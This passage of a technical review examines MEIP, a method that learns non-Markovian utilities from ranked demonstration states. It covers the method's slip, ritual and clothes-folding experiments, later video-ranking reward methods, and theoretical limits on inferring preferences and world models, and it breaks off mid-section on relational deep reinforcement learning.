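Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the least committed distribution that matches the demonstrated feature totals. MEIP applies the same principle to τ. Maximising $-\sum P\log P$ for a given average τ, with λ and μ as multipliers for the average and for the total probability, leads to the condition $-\log P - 1 + \lambda\tau + \mu = 0$ for each plan, so $P$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\tau)$. When actions have random outcomes, a factor $P_0$ brings in the transition probabilities:

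$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(\zeta)\exp\big(\lambda\,\tau(\zeta)\big)$$

With λ = 3, a plan with τ = 1 is about 7.4 times as probable as an otherwise equal plan with τ = 1/3. Xie and colleagues ask for an average τ close to 1 rather than exactly 1, because no finite λ would rule out every imperfect plan.

Grouping the pairs by their later state turns τ into a reward for each step:

$$R(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<i}\operatorname{sgn}\big(g(s_i)-g(s_j)\big)$$

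(One line of the 2020 paper reverses the subtraction, which would reward decline, but the paper's definition of τ has the right sign.) This reward is non-Markovian because it compares the current state with all the earlier ones. A half-folded shirt earns a positive reward after a flat shirt but would earn a negative one after a finished shirt. The sign function is essential because without it the differences would add up to $\sum_k (2k-m-1)\,g(s_k)$, which a Markovian reward could express if it also depended on the time step.

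### Training the ranking

Fitting $g$ by maximum likelihood means raising τ for the demonstrations and lowering it for the plans that the current model generates. But τ is constant until two states swap places and then jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues instead train a classifier on pairs of states, using three rules:

- In a demonstration, a later state should rank above an earlier one.
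- In a generated plan, a later state should rank no higher than an earlier one.
- A demonstrated state should rank at least as high as the generated state at the same step.

The classifier is a ranking support vector machine. It looks for small weights $w$ that satisfy the rules with a margin, and it pays for each violation $\xi_k$:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_k \xi_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat d_k\,\big(g(s_k^n)-g(s_k^m)\big) \ge 1-\xi_k,\ \ \xi_k\ge 0$$

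Here $\hat d_k$ is 1 or −1, depending on which state in pair $k$ should rank higher. The classifier only compares states from the same planning problem, but all the problems share the same weights. Problems with T-shirts and problems with sweaters can therefore train the same ranking, even though their states have different parts.

Once the generated plans match the demonstrations, the first two rules impose opposite requirements on the same pairs, and training should stop. Refitting the classifier on those pairs alone would erase the ranking, because the requirements cancel and the $\lVert w\rVert^2$ term then pushes the weights to zero.

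The generated plans come from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible plans and mostly explores branches that have scored well, but also explores others. In the ritual task described below, each search ran for 3,000 iterations, and the learner sampled five plans from the finished tree. The learner later uses the same search method to generate plans in the new environment, with that environment's model and the old ranking.

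### Searching for short concepts

All this assumes that $g$ has suitable concepts. MEIP builds them with a grammar. A basic concept applies a quantifier ("all", "some" or "the number of") or an aggregator (maximum, minimum or average) to a fluent over some class of objects. Examples are "the number of pieces of clay picked in stage 3" and "the longest edge". The grammar can also negate relations, join them with "and", swap their arguments, or chain them, so that a chain of "on" relations becomes "above". Xie and colleagues extended the existing concept languages by letting a concept take other concepts as its arguments.

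Each concept's value falls into one of several bins, and each bin has its own weights, so the ranking can rise until the host has four pieces of clay and then fall with a fifth.

Since the grammar can generate endless concepts, the search begins with those that use the fewest primitive fluents. It drops any concept whose value never changes from one state to another. It then tries adding each remaining concept in turn, retrains the ranking, and keeps the concept $C$ with the highest value of

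$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrated}}[\tau] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\tau]\,\big| + \log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is larger for simpler concepts. When the best gain falls below a threshold, the search moves on to more complex concepts, which replace simpler ones that carry the same information.

Comparing demonstrated plans with generated ones keeps the search from choosing a concept that merely counts steps. Such a concept would put every demonstration in perfect order, but it would do the same for every generated plan, so the difference would be zero.

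The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs its own training run. If 100 concepts are available at one level and the search accepts five, it takes 585 runs, or at least 1.75 million iterations of tree search at the ritual task's setting. The search is also greedy, so it can miss two concepts that help only in combination.

### The slip example

The first experiment uses the example from Littman and colleagues, in which $a_1$ always passes through a bad state on its way to the goal, while $a_2$ leads safely to the goal or, with probability $p$, into a trap. Xie and colleagues trained MEIP and maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations at $p = 0.1$ and tested both at $p = 0.3$. Each agent could simulate its environment while planning. Both behaved perfectly at 0.1. At 0.3, the MEIP agent still chose $a_2$ and followed the desired path as often as chance allowed, while the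 maximum-entropy IRL agent switched to $a_1$.

They also looked for the limits of this result. For $p$ below 0.24 the two methods hardly differed, and above 0.85 neither learned a meaningful utility. This upper limit contradicts their claim that the learned representation generalises "regardless of probability shift".

A short calculation that is not in the 2020 paper suggests that the limit can be much lower. Assume that every plan has three states, that the agent maximises expected τ, and that $g$ ranks the two bad states lowest, tied with each other, then the start, the harmless state and the goal. If every demonstration succeeds, the bad states appear only in generated plans, so the training rules push them below the start.

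Under $a_1$, the agent goes from the start to a bad state and then to the goal. One pair goes down and two go up, so τ is 1/3. Under $a_2$, a successful plan has a τ of 1. A plan that ends in the trap consists of the start and two copies of the trap, which makes two falling pairs and a tie, so τ is −2/3. The expected score of $a_2$ is therefore

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot\left(-\tfrac23\right) = 1-\tfrac53p$$

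| Slip probability $p$ | Expected τ of $a_1$ | Expected τ of $a_2$ | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | $a_2$ (right) |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | $a_2$ (right) |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | $a_1$ (wrong) |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.33 | $a_1$ (wrong) |

Above $p = 0.4$ the agent deliberately enters the bad state. The test at 0.3 happens to fall on the safe side.

The step rewards show why. Reaching the harmless state earns 1/3, each step in a bad state loses 1/3, and reaching the goal earns 2/3 whether or not the agent has been in a bad state. A bad state lowers the score but doesn't rule the plan out, so a high enough risk of the trap can outweigh it. Because each state's reward is a fixed number, the supposedly history-dependent reward is the same in this example as a Markovian reward without discounting, and maximum-entropy IRL could in principle have learned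 it. A heavier Markovian penalty would do slightly better. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 10 for each bad step, also without discounting, three-state plans stay correct up to $p = 0.476$.

The threshold of 0.4 depends on the assumed plan length and on whether plans continue after reaching the goal. If plans have $m$ states and the agent stays at the goal after reaching it, the threshold is $2/(3m-4)$. For five states this is about 0.18, so the agent would fail at 0.3. If a plan ends at the goal but continues in the trap, the threshold rises towards 2/3 as plans get longer.

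An agent that samples plans from the exponential formula, instead of maximising expected τ, has a different limit. Xie and colleagues drop λ on the grounds that the weights of $g$ can absorb it, but doubling $g$ changes no signs, so λ is effectively 1. Plans that begin with $a_2$ then have more total probability than plans that begin with $a_1$ as long as $p$ is below 0.60. With λ = 3 the limit would be 0.87, which may be how the method worked at values of $p$ as high as 0.85. The formula gives extra probability to lucky outcomes, as if the agent could choose them, which favours the right action here but would favour reckless gambles in other tasks.

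A small change to the objective, maximising the probability that τ is exactly 1, would remove the threshold. Here that is the probability of reaching the goal safely, so the agent would choose $a_2$ at every $p$ below 1. This turns the ranking into a yes-or-no rule like "not bad until goal", but it gives the agent no guidance in tasks where no perfectly ordered plan is possible.

### The ritual

The second experiment involves a structural change. Alex, a newcomer to a tribe, watches the chief conduct a ritual in three stages. The chief takes all the torches from the first stage, one or three pieces of bamboo from the second, and four pieces of clay from the third. Each stage has five objects of each kind during the demonstrations and six in the test. A host must visit every stage exactly once, which determines when the plan ends.

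Both methods used the concept language and found the right concepts: all the torches, some bamboo and four pieces of clay. Both also picked suitable quantities when there were six objects of each kind. Giving the baseline the same concepts was a good choice because it separates the effect of lifted concepts from that of learning an order.

The success with torches still needs explaining. Every demonstration had five torches, so "all the torches" and "five torches" fit equally well, just as "no block on a block" and "exactly four clear blocks" did for Munzer and colleagues. Both torch concepts involve the same predicate, so preferring simpler concepts doesn't favour either one. The search may have happened to try "all" first, or the action set may have helped, since it lets the host take "all" of the objects as well as any given number.

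To test whether the agents had learned the order of the stages, Xie and colleagues changed the environment's rules. When the rules allowed only the demonstrated order, both agents followed it, with a τ of 1 against the true order. When the agents could enter the stages in any order, the MEIP agent had a τ of 96.03%, while the maximum-entropy IRL agent failed to reproduce the order. Choosing an order at random would give an average τ of zero. With three stages, 96.03% means that about 6% of plans were wrong if each mistake swapped two neighbouring stages, or about 2% if each mistake reversed the whole order.

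It is less clear that Kendall's τ explains the result. Suppose the state records what the host is carrying, so that "torches picked" stays true for the rest of the ritual. Summed over the three states that follow the picks, the demonstrated order gives totals of 3 for torches, 2 for bamboo and 1 for clay. No other order or mixture of orders gives these totals, so maximum-entropy IRL would have to reproduce the demonstrated order to match them. It can miss the order only if its features register each pick once or are counted only in the final state. Xie and colleagues describe the basic predicate as recording whether the host carries an object from a given stage, which makes the baseline's failure puzzling.

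MEIP would have the opposite problem with such a state. If torches, bamboo and clay each make a separate contribution to $g$, the demonstrations require all three contributions to be positive. But then $g$ rises at every step whatever the order, so every order has a τ of 1. To score the demonstrated order above the others, MEIP needs a compound concept such as "clay picked while torches remain", with a negative weight. The grammar can express this, and Xie and colleagues say that the ritual's complex concepts encode relations between simpler ones. But ordinary IRL could also learn to avoid taking the clay first if it had the same compound concept. So the concept language may have contributed as much to learning the order as the ranking statistic did.

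### Did the demonstrator mean the order?

Reproducing the demonstrated order is a success only if the order is part of the task. The chief followed a convention, so Alex should follow it even when nothing enforces it. In the earlier example of blocks arriving through a chute, the person may have had no preference about the order, but MEIP would learn the same kind of ranking from both sets of demonstrations.

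Xie and colleagues expect no difference between MEIP and IRL when the order merely reflects what the environment allows. That is true while the constraint remains, but once it is gone, IRL can choose the quickest order, while MEIP keeps reproducing the old one. A robot that still places the largest block first may take longer for no benefit.

Demonstrations can be evidence of a preference for one order only if the world allows others. If three stages can come in any order and a host chooses at random, the chance that three rituals all follow the same order is 1 in 36, so repeating the order is good evidence of a preference. Xie and colleagues ran a control in which both agents had an unconstrained world model throughout, and the methods differed in the same way. But MEIP also kept the order when the model had enforced it during learning, even though those demonstrations gave no evidence that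 the host preferred it.

Some of the same researchers ran into this problem in a follow-up, *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the ranking with a neural policy that depends on a window of recent states. The demonstrations were cubic curves on a plane. At each step the horizontal position increased by 0.1, and the policy chose the vertical change. To continue a cubic curve, the policy needs the last four positions, including the current one, because the curve's slope and curvature can't be determined from the current position alone. A policy given only the current position never learned to draw cubics. With four positions it learned quickly, and with six it did just as well after more training, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact amount of memory in advance.

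Qin and colleagues then used the learned objective to plan a path to a given goal. The path curved through states that weren't needed to get there, while a hand-designed Markovian reward produced the shortest path. They compare this with over-imitation in children. In one experiment, young children and chimpanzees watched someone open a puzzle box using both useful and useless actions. When the box was transparent, so the useless actions were obvious, the chimpanzees skipped them, but the children still copied everything.

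The researchers ask whether their very flexible model is simply overfitting, but its behaviour might also be right. The detour is part of the task if the curve represents a comfortable ride for a passenger, which was one of their motivations, but it wastes time if the passenger only wants to arrive. The curves alone don't show which the passenger wants, so a more accurate sequence model wouldn't either.

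### Folding clothes

In the third and most ambitious experiment, people folded a shirt or sweater in a simulator by drawing a line across it, and the simulator flipped the smaller part behind the larger one. Nobody told them which concepts mattered, and they followed their own habits and ideas of a good fold. Xie and colleagues collected 15 sequences. MEIP then planned folds for new garments whose outlines differed from the training garments in the number, position and direction of their edges.

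The published results are pictures of folds that look successful. Xie and colleagues report no success rate, no comparison with another method, and neither of the agreement scores that their own evaluation procedure calls for. The pictures show that the system can produce sensible folds for garments with a different structure, but not how often it does.

They also do not show that the learned ranking was responsible. The set of possible folding lines was too large for tree search, so the system proposed folds near those in the demonstrations, drawing each parameter of the line from a normal distribution centred on demonstrated values. Even a planner with a poor ranking might produce reasonable folds from these proposals. Running the same search with a random ranking would have shown how much the learned ranking adds.

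An earlier UCLA thesis, *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, also studies how a physical robot can learn to fold clothes from a few visual observations and treats utility as essential for generalisation.

None of the three experiments combines a probability shift with a structural change. The slip example has no objects, and the tests with the ritual and the clothes did not change the probabilities. A version of the ritual in which the host sometimes drops things would have tested both. The experiments also compare against only one other method, maximum-entropy IRL. Xie and colleagues did not test against the relational IRL of Munzer and colleagues or the temporal rules of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, though they cite each as an attempt at one half of the problem.

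### Ranking video frames by time

Learning from the order of states has since become a common way to get rewards from video in robotics. These later methods start from images instead of hand-written fluents, but they also assume that later states in a good demonstration are better. *Rank2Reward* (2024) learns a score by predicting which of two frames comes later, without a record of the demonstrator's actions. It is trained similarly to MEIP's pairwise classifier, but also uses ideas from adversarial imitation to discourage the policy from exploiting the score.

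Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) come even closer to MEIP in *Rank-Then-Act*, where a rank correlation is the agent's only reward. They train a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, to put shuffled frames of expert videos back in order. They then keep the model fixed while an agent practises. Every 15 steps, the model ranks the agent's recent frames without being given their order, and the reward is Spearman's correlation (a close relative of Kendall's τ) between this ranking and the true order.

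The tests used three levels of Catrap, a puzzle game, and the first level of Kirby, a longer platform game. The table shows average success rates. The last row is for agents rewarded only for finishing the level.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rank-Then-Act* | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| *Rank2Reward* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | not tested |
| Finishing the level | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

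The order of frames helped guide the agents in the puzzles, where a reward at the end is hard to find by chance. It helped much less in Kirby. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on Catrap's fourth level.

The ranking model transferred surprisingly well. When it was trained on robot-arm demonstrations instead of game videos, the agent reached success rates of 1.00, 0.87 and 0.53 on the three Catrap levels. When it was trained on videos of people assembling sofas, the rates were 1.00, 0.07 and 0.20. These tests support keeping an ordering fixed while the agent learns a new policy, even when the scene changes much more than it does when a garment has extra edges. However, the agent trained anew in each game, and the environments did not isolate a change in probabilities or causal constraints.

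The same experiments also show how a good ordering can mislead. In robot tasks, some failed attempts received high scores because their movements looked plausible. Maksyuta and colleagues also built sequences that ran forwards and then backwards, with no overall progress. With very short windows, the accumulated reward kept rising anyway. Longer windows corrected this, but very long ones diluted the signal almost to zero.

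*TimeRewarder* (2025) describes a related risk for models that train only on successful demonstrations. An exploring agent will inevitably reach unfamiliar situations, where the model may overrate the agent's failures or underrate its successes. MEIP at least trains on plans it generates, which include mistakes, but only those its search happens to make.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, which surveys 114 methods and runs a new test of 27 evaluators. They point out that agreement with frame order in successful demonstrations is a weak test, because any score that rises with time passes it. Their benchmark therefore uses 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which the robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or achieves something and then loses it.

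The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the recording had run more closely than the state of the task. One model that compares earlier and later states detected fewer than half of the cases in which an achievement was lost.

For MEIP, the equivalent test would be a ritual in which the host picks up the torches and then drops them. A correct ranking should fall when the torches drop and recover when the host retrieves them. Xie and colleagues tested new quantities and a freer order of stages, but in the ritual and the folding task every demonstration moved forwards from start to finish.

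## What has to be specified by hand, and what fails without it?

MEIP learns a ranking from demonstrations, but Xie and colleagues first specified by hand most of what it uses to build that ranking. For the folding task, they provided a parser that finds the parts of a garment, ten relations and functions that describe those parts, a grammar for combining them, and a simulator of folds. They also assumed that people mostly follow their own order of preference when demonstrating. Relational IRL, reward machines and temporal logic depend on similar hand-specified input.

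### Finding the objects

The parser turns a picture of a garment into a tree of polygons, each with edges, and each edge has two vertices with coordinates. A plain shirt starts as three polygons, and folding can add more. Because folds hide some polygons under others, the parser also records the order of the layers. Every concept applies to these parts, so the parser determines what "all", "some" and "the longest" refer to.

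Xie and colleagues ignore errors in perception. Suppose a wrinkle makes the parser split a 60-centimetre hem into pieces of 35 and 25 centimetres. "The longest edge" may then refer to a side seam, even though nobody has touched the shirt, and a ranking that uses this concept will change too.

Concepts about whole groups are just as fragile. If a camera detects each of six torches with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it detects all six only about 74% of the time. When it misses one, the host can leave that torch behind and "all the torches picked" will still evaluate to true.

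### Choosing the vocabulary

The vocabulary for cloth has five functions and five relations:

- **Functions:** the length of an edge, the distance between two vertices, the distance from a vertex to an edge, and two visual features of a polygon, "logo" and "neck"
- **Relations:** parallel, perpendicular, vertex on edge, edge on edge, and vertex in polygon

The ranking function $g$ depends on a state only through concepts built from this list. If two states agree on all ten items, they get the same rank and the pair contributes nothing to τ. For example, the list has nothing about buttons, so the ranking could not reflect a habit of buttoning a shirt before folding it. The list also lacks "symmetric", which Xie and colleagues use to explain lifted utilities. MEIP would have to build symmetry from distances and angles.

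The ritual needs only one basic relation, which records whether the host carries an object of a given type from a given stage. Three types, three stages and three quantifiers ("all", "some" and "the number of") give 27 basic concepts, including the three correct ones.

Without "the number of", MEIP could not express "four pieces of clay". "Some clay" is true and "all the clay" is false whether the host has taken one, two, three or four of the five pieces, so the ranking cannot distinguish these cases. With six pieces in the test, a host who chose at random among the numbers that fit "some but not all" would take four only one time in five. A logic with an equality sign could express "four" by stating that four different pieces are picked and every picked piece is one of those four, but the ritual's vocabulary has no equality relation.

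### Preferring short concepts

The grammar can produce long concepts that fit the recorded folding sequences and little else. Such concepts might put every demonstration in perfect order but be useless for a new garment. MEIP guards against this by favouring simple concepts, and Xie and colleagues assume that this preference always outweighs any improvement in fit.

However, a preference for short concepts favours those the designer chose to include in the vocabulary, because a concept's length depends on that vocabulary. Symmetry is a short concept if the designer includes it and a long one otherwise. If the designer included "looks like a state in the demonstrations", memorising the demonstrations would become one of the simplest options.

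### Predicting what actions do

MEIP needs an action model to generate plans during learning, and it receives a new one for each test environment. In the first experiment the new model is a simulator with the new slip probability, in the ritual it is a description of the new objects and rules, and in the clothing task it is a routine that predicts the result of a fold.

MEIP transfers an objective but no knowledge of how the world works. A person who has learned to fold cotton shirts may know what a well-folded silk shirt looks like but still has to learn that silk slides. In their tests, Xie and colleagues gave the agent this kind of knowledge, so it did not have to learn it.

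An agent with a correct objective can still choose badly if its model of the environment is outdated. In the earlier example of the worn gripper, an agent with the true reward but the old success rates would choose the direct path instead of the better detour. The shaped reward led to the same mistake even with a correct model, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward or the model is wrong.

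An outdated model can also hide a bad objective. In the slip example, a reward with a penalty of 0.2 for each bad step makes the agent switch to the wrong action at $p = 0.3$. If the agent were still planning with $p = 0.1$, it would keep choosing the right action.

The ritual shows how much a model can contribute to a good score. Both methods had a perfect τ when the model allowed only the demonstrated order, but an agent with random weights would have had one too, because no other order was possible.

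Errors in the model can also distort learning. Suppose the chief has to visit the stages in a fixed order, but the learner's model allows any order. The search will then generate plans that the chief could not have carried out, and the learner will treat the required order as the chief's preference.

An agent usually can't work out the new model from experience in the old environment alone. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. It must then treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match everything the system has observed but predict different results for the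 new patients. Their equations give the following rates of good outcomes.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The objective is the same with both models, but the best treatment for the new patients is B under the first and A under the second. So someone who knows the system's objective still can't predict its choice without knowing which model it uses.

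A versatile agent needs a model even if its policy is trained directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, while IRL derives a goal from a policy and a model. They prove that one can also derive a model from a policy and its goals. Their algorithm offers the agent pairs of alternative goals, and each choice reveals which goal the agent is more likely to achieve.

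Suppose the agent can pursue any goal with up to $n$ successive parts, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The algorithm then recovers each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, with $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.06. The agent's policy therefore contains a fairly accurate model, even if nobody built one into it.

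The theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which is true of stacking blocks but not of Xie and colleagues' irreversible folds. It also assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions.

An earlier theorem addresses changes in the environment more directly. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. But their proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions, and does not cover adding new variables, so it does not apply to a robot that moves blocks and encounters a fifth one.

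### How much has the designer already done?

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will find their assumptions too strong. They argue that supplying the entities, relations and action model isolates the question of how to learn a utility. This is a good reason to make these assumptions in an experiment, because if perception and prediction are perfect, they cannot be the cause of a failure.

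They also point out that early work on IRL made similar assumptions. This precedent is less convincing because most early methods did not have to generalise to new objects. For example, Ziebart and colleagues also chose their 22 road features by hand, but they tested the learned weights on the same road network. Connecting a T-shirt to a hoodie requires much more of the vocabulary.

The main objection is that whoever picks the vocabulary has already done much of the generalising. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this criticism of AI programs such as BACON, a model of scientific discovery. They argued that these programs start from hand-coded representations and so ignore the process of making sense of raw data. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the representations, because they thought perception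 could not be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

The ritual gives the objection considerable support. Both methods coped with the change from five objects to six, and both used the same concept language. But this doesn't require the stronger claim that perception and thinking are inseparable. One parser might describe many garments well enough for many tasks, and a learner would still have to work out which descriptions matter to the demonstrator.

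An experiment could measure the designer's contribution by having people who had not seen the test garments write the vocabulary, or by removing a useful relation and adding 50 irrelevant ones. Xie and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Modelling the demonstrator

The learner also needs a rule that connects what people want to what they do. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes people choose higher-reward sequences more often, and MEIP assumes they usually move up their own ranking. If the rule is wrong, the learner may fit the demonstrations perfectly and still infer the wrong objective.

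Some errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator are harmless. Skalse and Abate found that a model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds, including errors about how random the demonstrator's choices are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, reports that the maximum causal entropy model tolerates an incorrect weight on the entropy bonus but no other error.

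Errors about the environment are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the learner's transition probabilities or discount factor are even slightly wrong, the error in the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

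For example, suppose a reward includes a bonus of 1 when a block lands safely and a penalty of 9 when it falls. If the learner's model assumes that 90% of blocks land safely, these terms average to zero, so the learner cannot detect them in the demonstrations. If the true rate is 89%, they average to −0.1. Multiplying both terms by 1,000 still gives an average of zero under the learner's model, but the true average becomes −100.

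Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid this result, provided the true reward is still among them. This is another reason to keep the vocabulary small and the concepts short, which leaves less room for large terms that happen to cancel.

A demonstrator may also still be learning the task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a person whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero over time (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). An observer can learn the best actions by assuming that the person's latest choice in each state is the best one. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the rewards, because such a person may reveal only which action is best.

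Knowing only which action a person prefers is enough to copy them in the same environment, but not to weigh a new risk or cost. The learned objective is more likely to generalise if the person keeps choosing with some randomness while their estimates of the rewards become accurate, because how often they choose each action then shows how much better one action is than another.

### Goals or irrationality?

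Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot infer both the demonstrator's rationality and their objective from behaviour alone. They represent a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The pair only has to satisfy $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy. Every reward does so with some planner, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

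Suppose the learner knows exactly how someone would fold any garment. The obvious explanation is that the person likes neat shirts and plans fairly well, but at least four others also fit:

- The person has no preferences and simply folds this way.
- The person wants only to make these exact moves.
- The person hates these exact moves and always does whatever they hate most.
- The person likes badly folded shirts but plans so perversely that the shirts come out neat.

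Demonstrations in more environments can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but they do not help here, because each of these planners can also account for whatever the person does in the new environments.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the obvious one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and reward fitting the behaviour can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the first three explanations, so in a reasonable programming language these three are close to the simplest possible. The fourth reverses the signs of the obvious explanation, so it is about as simple as that explanation.

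Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the obvious explanation is considerably more complex than the first three, because it has to specify all the person's biases. One such bias is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for chocolate or wine. Their case for this conjecture is weak. An explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour, particularly if goals and plans cause that behaviour. A similar argument would suggest that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe.

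The problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is false. If reversing the signs adds three bits to the program and each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the odds in favour of the right reward are only 8 to 1. Observing more behaviour will not improve these odds, because both explanations predict it equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about preferences or rationality, which observation cannot supply. MEIP, for example, assumes that demonstrators usually move towards states they prefer. This rules out the perverse planner, but it also means that MEIP treats a meaningless habit, such as always folding the left sleeve first, as a preference.

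Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, explains that the result does not mean nobody can know what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for an algorithm to interpret psychology papers, fiction and other writing about people. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too hard to separate for this to work. He argues, for example, that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste. The algorithm would therefore need to understand preferences before it could learn about them from people's writing.

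In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since different biases may affect each. When the task is folding clothes, an experimenter could ask the demonstrators to rate folds as well as perform them. If they always start with the left sleeve but give equal ratings to shirts folded in either order, the habit is probably a quirk. This still assumes that ratings are a better guide to preferences than actions are in such cases, but the assumption is modest and experimenters can state it openly.

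### When the vocabulary itself changes

A utility function can also lose its meaning when an agent replaces its description of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer calculate its utility.

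De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s'$, the new utility is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

A second map, ψ, translates in the other direction. An algorithm adjusts both maps so that each model can stand in for the other. For example, predicting an action's effect in the new model should give nearly the same result as translating the state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating back. The predicted sensor readings should also be the same for a state and its translation.

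He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four cells at first and is then corrected to five. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the two right ends with near certainty, so the new utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as desired. It matched the middle cell of the new corridor about equally with the two inner cells of the old one.

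The ends are easy to match because the agent's sensors detect them in both models. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second cell and about 0.5 to the third. Whether the third cell should get half the utility depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second, and neither model contains that information. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It requires the sensors and possible actions to stay the same, and the computation is impractical for large models.

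Lifted concepts such as on(X, Y) need no translation when only the number of objects changes, so the same definition applies to a fifth block. But if the basic terms change, someone has to redefine the concepts that depend on them. For example, if a new parser described cloth as a mesh of thousands of points, "the longest edge" would have no value until someone defined an edge in terms of those points.

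Some concepts are certain to survive such a change. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose either of two separate parts of the observations is enough alone to determine a concept in the first model. If the second model's hidden variables account for everything the two parts have in common, they must determine the concept too. This holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

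Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is an example, because either of two distant regions is enough to determine it. Any model that explains what the regions have in common must therefore contain enough information to work out the temperature, whether or not it represents atoms. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it.

The same reasoning applies to part of the ritual. If two photographs of the host's tray each show four pieces of clay, a new model that explains what the photographs have in common must preserve the number. But the relation in the ritual also specifies which stage the clay came from. The photographs may look the same whatever the stage, so they do not guarantee that the new model will preserve this part of the concept.

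## Could relational inductive biases in deep reinforcement learning replace those specifications?

Xie and colleagues point to a development that could make a hand-written vocabulary unnecessary. By 2020, some deep reinforcement learning agents had learned to pick out entities and relations with only a relational inductive bias to help them, which is a feature of a network's design that favours solutions expressed as interactions among entities. A designer who relies on such a bias assumes that relations are likely to matter but doesn't specify what they are. Xie and colleagues suggest that their model could use these networks, but leave this to future work.

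The agent they have in mind comes from *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018), which they cite in its 2019 conference version.

### An agent that learns its own relations

The agent receives a picture and chooses an action. A small convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of cells by applying the same local filters all over it. Each cell is a short list of numbers, to which the agent adds the cell's x and y coordinates. The agent then treats every cell as an entity, whether it shows an object or empty floor.

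Next, self-attention compares every cell with every other. The network computes three vectors for each cell, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one cell's query with another cell's key measures how relevant the second cell is to the first. With the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ numbers in each key vector, the result is

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

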